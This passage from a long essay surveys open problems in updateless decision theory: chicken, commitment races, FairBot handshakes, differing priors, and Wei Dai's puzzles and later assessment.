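A UDT agent, like Alice with her policy of always daring, does very well against an opponent that predicts its policy and best-responds to it. With these payoffs, a policy of going straight whatever happens gets the agent 4. The policy also protects the agent from bullies, because a driver who threatens to go straight gains nothing by it.

*Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes UDT as deciding "before" other agents in this sense. "Before" refers to the order of reasoning, not time, so the UDT agent could choose its policy a year after the other driver chose an act, as long as the other driver had correctly predicted the policy and treated it as fixed.

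Against a second UDT agent, this advantage disappears. Each agent can commit to going straight or wait to find out the other's policy. If only one commits, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash. Suppose that if both wait, both swerve. The choice between committing and waiting then has the same payoffs as the original game.

Now suppose each agent's prior gives a 40% chance that the other will commit. Committing has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, compared with 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 for waiting, so both commit and get 0. Each has correctly followed its prior, but if either had first seen that the other was committed, it would have swerved and both would have done better.

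### Demski's critique

Cases like this led Demski to write in 2019 that UDT was wrong in spirit, not just in detail. A UDT agent wants the option of moving first in every game, so that everyone else has to respond to its policy. It also wants to know how the others would respond to each policy it might choose. It can't generally have both against another UDT agent, because the more it learns about the other's policy, the more it lets the other go first. Demski called the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

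The race also gives each agent less time to make a harder choice. A driver in chicken has two possible acts, so there are four ways to respond to the other driver's act, 16 ways to respond to the other's choice among those four, and 65,536 ways to respond to the other's choice among those 16. An agent that hopes to outmaneuver the other by moving up a level has far more options to consider, but it has to decide quickly, and in a way the other can easily predict, if it wants the other to take its policy into account.

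Players usually reach an equilibrium through experience, as drivers do when they learn which side of the road other people use. Game theorists often model this as playing the same game many times, either in reality or in the players' imagination. A UDT agent that fixes its policy before learning anything has no such experience. In chicken, a traffic light that picked one driver at random to go straight would give each driver an average payoff of 2.5, and neither would gain by disobeying it. But both drivers' policies would have to refer to the same light.

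UDT agents were supposed to manage without experience by reasoning about each other's code. The best-known model is FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, two FairBots can each prove that the other cooperates, so both do. Demski calls this a handshake, and he points out that one can calculate the result as if the game had many rounds:

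1. In each round, "the opponent provably cooperates" counts as true if the opponent has cooperated in every earlier round.
2. In the first round there are no earlier rounds, so FairBot cooperates.
3. Against another FairBot, it keeps cooperating forever, and that is its final answer.
4. Against a program that always defects, it defects from the second round on, and that is its final answer.

This is the same as Grim Trigger, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates until the other first defects and then defects forever. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, repeated games have many equilibria, some of them very bad. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two who use Grim Trigger. The handshake therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where the players still need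 a reason to expect the good equilibrium. Chicken is harder still because the two drivers prefer different equilibria.

Demski concluded that agents need some kind of learning to select an equilibrium, though he offered this as an intuition, not a proof. He still thought it wise to be updateless about ordinary facts, but no longer thought it made sense to be updateless about mathematical ones. He was uncomfortable about treating the two so differently.

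### Separate veils of ignorance

UDT resembles the idea in moral philosophy that people should agree on rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. Versions of one agent that see different results of a coin toss can coordinate in this way because they have the same prior.

Two separate agents may not share a prior. Economists often assume that everyone starts with a common one, and Demski thinks this is roughly true of people because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. But an updateless agent sets that learning aside. There is no reason to expect the prior it falls back on to match another agent's, and while it reasons only from that prior, it can't find out which prior the other agent is using.

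In the example above, the first driver's prior might give an 80% chance that the second will commit. The first driver would then wait, since waiting has an expected payoff of 1.4 and committing 0.8. If the second driver's prior gives a 20% chance that the first will commit, the second driver commits, so the first gets 1 and the second gets 4. They avoid a crash only because their priors happen to differ in this way.

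The same difficulty affects Dai's paperclip and staple maximizers. If one had started out 90% sure that the digit of pi was odd and the other only 50% sure, they could disagree about the terms of the deal they would have made then.

Demski suggested that agents might learn to be updateless, using a learning method that gets the right answers in the problems UDT was designed for. Agents that built their veils carefully, to reflect accurately what was possible, might be more likely to end up behind matching ones. He didn't know whether this would work, and thought a more radical departure from UDT might be necessary.

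A commenter on Demski's essay replied that no player can be best in games with several players, because each player's success depends on the others. For any program in the prisoner's dilemma, one can write another that defects against only that program. Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone. Ordinary decision theory doesn't offer an act that is best in every environment either, but it does identify the best act given one's uncertainty. He wanted something similar for games and didn't think UDT supplied it.

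### A driver that searches for proofs

Another commenter thought Demski was too pessimistic and defined a UDT agent that seemed to handle chicken well. For each act *a*, the agent finds the highest *u* for which it can prove "if I do *a*, my utility will be at least *u*". It then performs the act with the highest guarantee. In symbols,

UDT = argmax*ₐ* max*ᵤ* □("UDT = *a* implies utility ≥ *u*"),

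where □ means "it is provable that".

In chicken, swerving guarantees at least 1. Going straight guarantees 4 if the agent can prove that the other driver would then swerve, and only 0 otherwise. So against most opponents, the agent swerves unless it has such a proof. With the payoffs above, it gets the following results.

| Opponent | What the UDT agent does | UDT agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Swerves | 3 |
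| A madman who never swerves | Swerves | 1 |
| A driver who swerves if the UDT agent doesn't | Goes straight | 4 |

Against its copy, the agent can prove that both will do the same thing, so swerving guarantees 3 and going straight guarantees nothing. The commenter believed that clever opponents couldn't exploit this agent. If a sane driver turned into a madman because UDT swerves for madmen, UDT could crash on purpose, and a driver who foresaw this would stay sane.

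Dai asked the commenter to imagine being a human who plays against this agent, which has far more computing power and can simulate the human within its proofs. Dai said he wouldn't swerve. The agent would simulate him, find that he goes straight, and conclude that it should swerve, so he would get 4 and the agent would get 1. The formula doesn't make the agent crash on purpose, because the agent has already proved what he will do by the time it compares its options, and it treats that as fixed. It would need logical updatelessness to choose to crash.

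The commenter conceded the point but added that the human has to trust that the agent's axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the agent could prove anything, including that the human will swerve, and it might go straight. A human who assumes consistency can predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself, because the agent can't prove its own axioms consistent.

The weaker player wins here for the same reason that B did badly in the prisoner's dilemma with unequal thinking time. Dai suggested in 2009 that if A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B moves first in the order of reasoning, because A has to take B's decision as given. Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept that a less capable agent could win this way. He held that greater computing power shouldn't harm a rational agent, and he argued that if both players want to move first, probably neither will, but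 he didn't have a theory that produced this result.

### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes the general pattern for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, in that they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, in that they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Each can gain a great deal by committing before it learns of the other's commitments. In chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs out at once, they crash.

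Agents that commit themselves with good intentions can still end up fighting. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

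The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can give very similar splits. Suppose two AIs have to divide a pie. The first AI's utility is its share, *s*, and the second's is the square root of its own share, 1 − *s*. The Nash solution maximizes *s* × √(1 − *s*), which gives the first AI 66.7% of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets *s* equal to √(1 − *s*), which gives it 61.8%. If each AI prefers the rule that favors it, they go to war over less than 5% of the pie.

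Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would foresee this and commit to something better. He replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to know what would be better. He compares this to his own first encounter with updatelessness, when he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that AI systems could make commitments far more easily, by changing their code. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

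### Learning against strategic advantage

In 2024, Soto argued that updatelessness doesn't solve this problem, because an agent faces a trade-off over every fact it might learn. Letting its action depend on the fact can help it respond better to the world, but also lets others influence the action by changing the fact or predicting how the agent will respond. A driver who swerves only when the other won't avoids crashes, but anyone who knows this can make the driver swerve by going straight.

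Working out what the other driver will do has the same effect as seeing it. A driver who considers the other's incentives for a few minutes may realize that the other is bound to go straight, and then find it hard to justify going straight too. A driver who anticipates this may commit to going straight after three seconds of thought, based on a vague impression that most drivers are timid. If the impression is wrong, the driver can't correct it. Soto compares such agents to gamblers who stake everything on a favorable bet. These gamblers may have the highest expected winnings, but more cautious players tend to last longer.

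An agent cannot escape the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit it as before, and otherwise the agent is being updateless about those facts.

Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes updatelessness. On his account, an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to each new fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. If it learns that the other driver is committed to going straight, it still doesn't have to swerve. Its updatelessness therefore stops information from harming it, unless somebody punishes it merely for having learned something.

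Soto accepted this description and said his argument was compatible with it. In his trade-off, an agent has to use its prior to decide whether to let an act depend on a fact. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and two of them may each choose to ignore the other's commitment. In the example with the 40% chance, neither driver would swerve even if both could read each other's code in full just before impact, because each had chosen a policy of going straight whatever it learned.

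Soto's answer seems right about chicken. Yudkowsky's account shows why an updateless agent doesn't fear information, but the agent's response to information still depends on a policy chosen without it. The two still disagree about how likely advanced agents are to have clashing priors. Yudkowsky expects such agents to find some way to cooperate. Soto compares their task to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves, because each side also gets better at exploiting the other. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent agents would coordinate easily.

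An agent that ignores its observations but still uses what it computes would lose to Dai's human driver too. Soto also doubted that everyone would adopt that rule, since any agent that refused could exploit those that followed it. Open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a new possibility, could repair some rash commitments, but in Soto's view it doesn't remove the trade-off.

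### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky has described how he would respond to someone who tries to win a commitment race. Suppose he and another person can share $10, and he thinks an even split is fair. The other person demands $6 and will leave both with nothing if he refuses. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person would get slightly less than $5 on average. They therefore gain nothing by demanding more than the fair share, however early they committed to the demand.

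The same method works in chicken if both drivers regard swerving together as fair. If one driver insists on going straight, the other would swerve with a probability slightly below 3/4. The insistent driver then expects slightly less than 4 × 3/4 = 3, so insisting is no better than swerving. In the case of the two AIs dividing a pie, the second would accept the first's demand about 93% of the time. They would still fight occasionally, but a small disagreement about fairness would no longer guarantee a war.

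This is a clear improvement on always giving in or never doing so. But when the other driver really is committed, swerving with probability 3/4 is worth only 0.75, while always swerving is worth 1. The method deters people who respond to incentives, but not someone who committed in the hope that everyone else would give in. Dai didn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought the answer might instead be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as possible, perhaps while also trading and cooperating. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have.

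In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent can resist being influenced by not simulating the other side until it has committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still claimed that the proposal could prevent disaster if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly.

### A few causal agents among many updateless ones

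An updateless agent has trouble playing Chicken against another updateless agent. In a puzzle that Dai devised in August 2009, the trouble comes from a minority of agents that aren't updateless. Omega has two AIs that follow timeless decision theory (TDT) and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other staples. You design a third AI, and Omega shows its code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it faces. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

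If you submit a causal agent, it defects. Each TDT agent is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or yours. Cooperating is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5. Defecting is worth 1, because the other TDT agent reasons the same way and would defect too. The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and your agent gets 6. If you submit a TDT agent, everyone cooperates and it gets 5.

The result also holds in a population much larger than three. Where a fraction *c* are causal agents, an updateless agent expects 5(1 − *c*) if the updateless agents all cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate as long as *c* is below 4/5. A causal agent then expects 6(1 − *c*) + *c* = 6 − 5*c*, which is one more than an updateless agent expects. If agents that do better become more common, the causal agents will spread until they make up four-fifths of the population, after which everyone defects and gets 1.

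Suppose you are a TDT agent facing this puzzle in person, and only you can rewrite yourself. If you decide to defect, the others will decide the same and you get 1. If you instead rewrite yourself as a program that defects, the others can't do the same, so they keep cooperating and you get 6. You would therefore give up as much as one unit to rewrite yourself. The fairness assumption in the tiling theorems rules out such cases.

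Yudkowsky replied with the related point that the TDT agents respond to how your agent decides, not just to what it decides, so his claim that TDT agents wouldn't want to change doesn't cover this puzzle. He also asked what would happen if the TDT agents defected whenever you submitted a causal agent. You would then get 1 instead of 6 and would do better to submit a TDT agent. The situation would be very like chicken, because carrying out the threat would lower each TDT agent's payoff by 1.5, and they would do better to back down if you were going to submit a causal agent regardless.

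When Dai raised the puzzle again in 2023, a commenter argued that it doesn't support causal reasoning, because any agent that can act differently from the rest without being noticed has the advantage. Dai answered that UDT agents were supposed to cooperate even if their code differed somewhat, since otherwise their cooperation would have little practical importance. He was troubled that a causal agent among many UDT agents has no reason to become more like them, since one of the main arguments for UDT was that other agents would want to change into something like it.

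### Dai's later assessment

The population puzzle is one of seven major problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. The other six are:

- Humans seem to have selfish values of the kind UDT can't represent, and an agent with such values would want to change them.
- Commitment races also occur in the order of reasoning, and it is unclear how to make logical updatelessness work.
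- When people disagree about how to reason from the fact that they exist, UDT treats the disagreement as one about preferences. Dai asks whether this is right and where the preferences would come from.
- Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for causal ones.
- It is unclear how humans, without their own source code, should judge which other decisions go with theirs.
- Nobody has settled how to define "if my algorithm returned this output", or shown that any definition leads to sensible decisions.

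Dai thought MIRI was wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought showed that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realized. The field had gone from one large open problem, the dispute between causal and evidential reasoning, to many. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven problems. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it.

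Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize* in November 2025. He wanted company leaders and officials to know that such problems exist before they decide whether to build or release very powerful AI. He found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about explaining them all.

In response to the entry on bargaining and mathematical uncertainty, one commenter imagined two powerful AIs negotiating over a digit of pi. If they can compute the digit, one of them will turn out to have nothing to offer. If the digit is too distant for either to compute, both may treat it as an even bet and agree to share. This advice is sensible when neither AI can compute the digit. When they can, it amounts to keeping control, and it doesn't answer the staple maximizer's argument.

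Another commenter asked whether anyone outside MIRI's circle had made progress on the listed problems. Dai mentioned researchers associated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, who had done a lot of work on decision theory, mostly after he had moved on to other subjects. He wasn't sure how much of it was progress.
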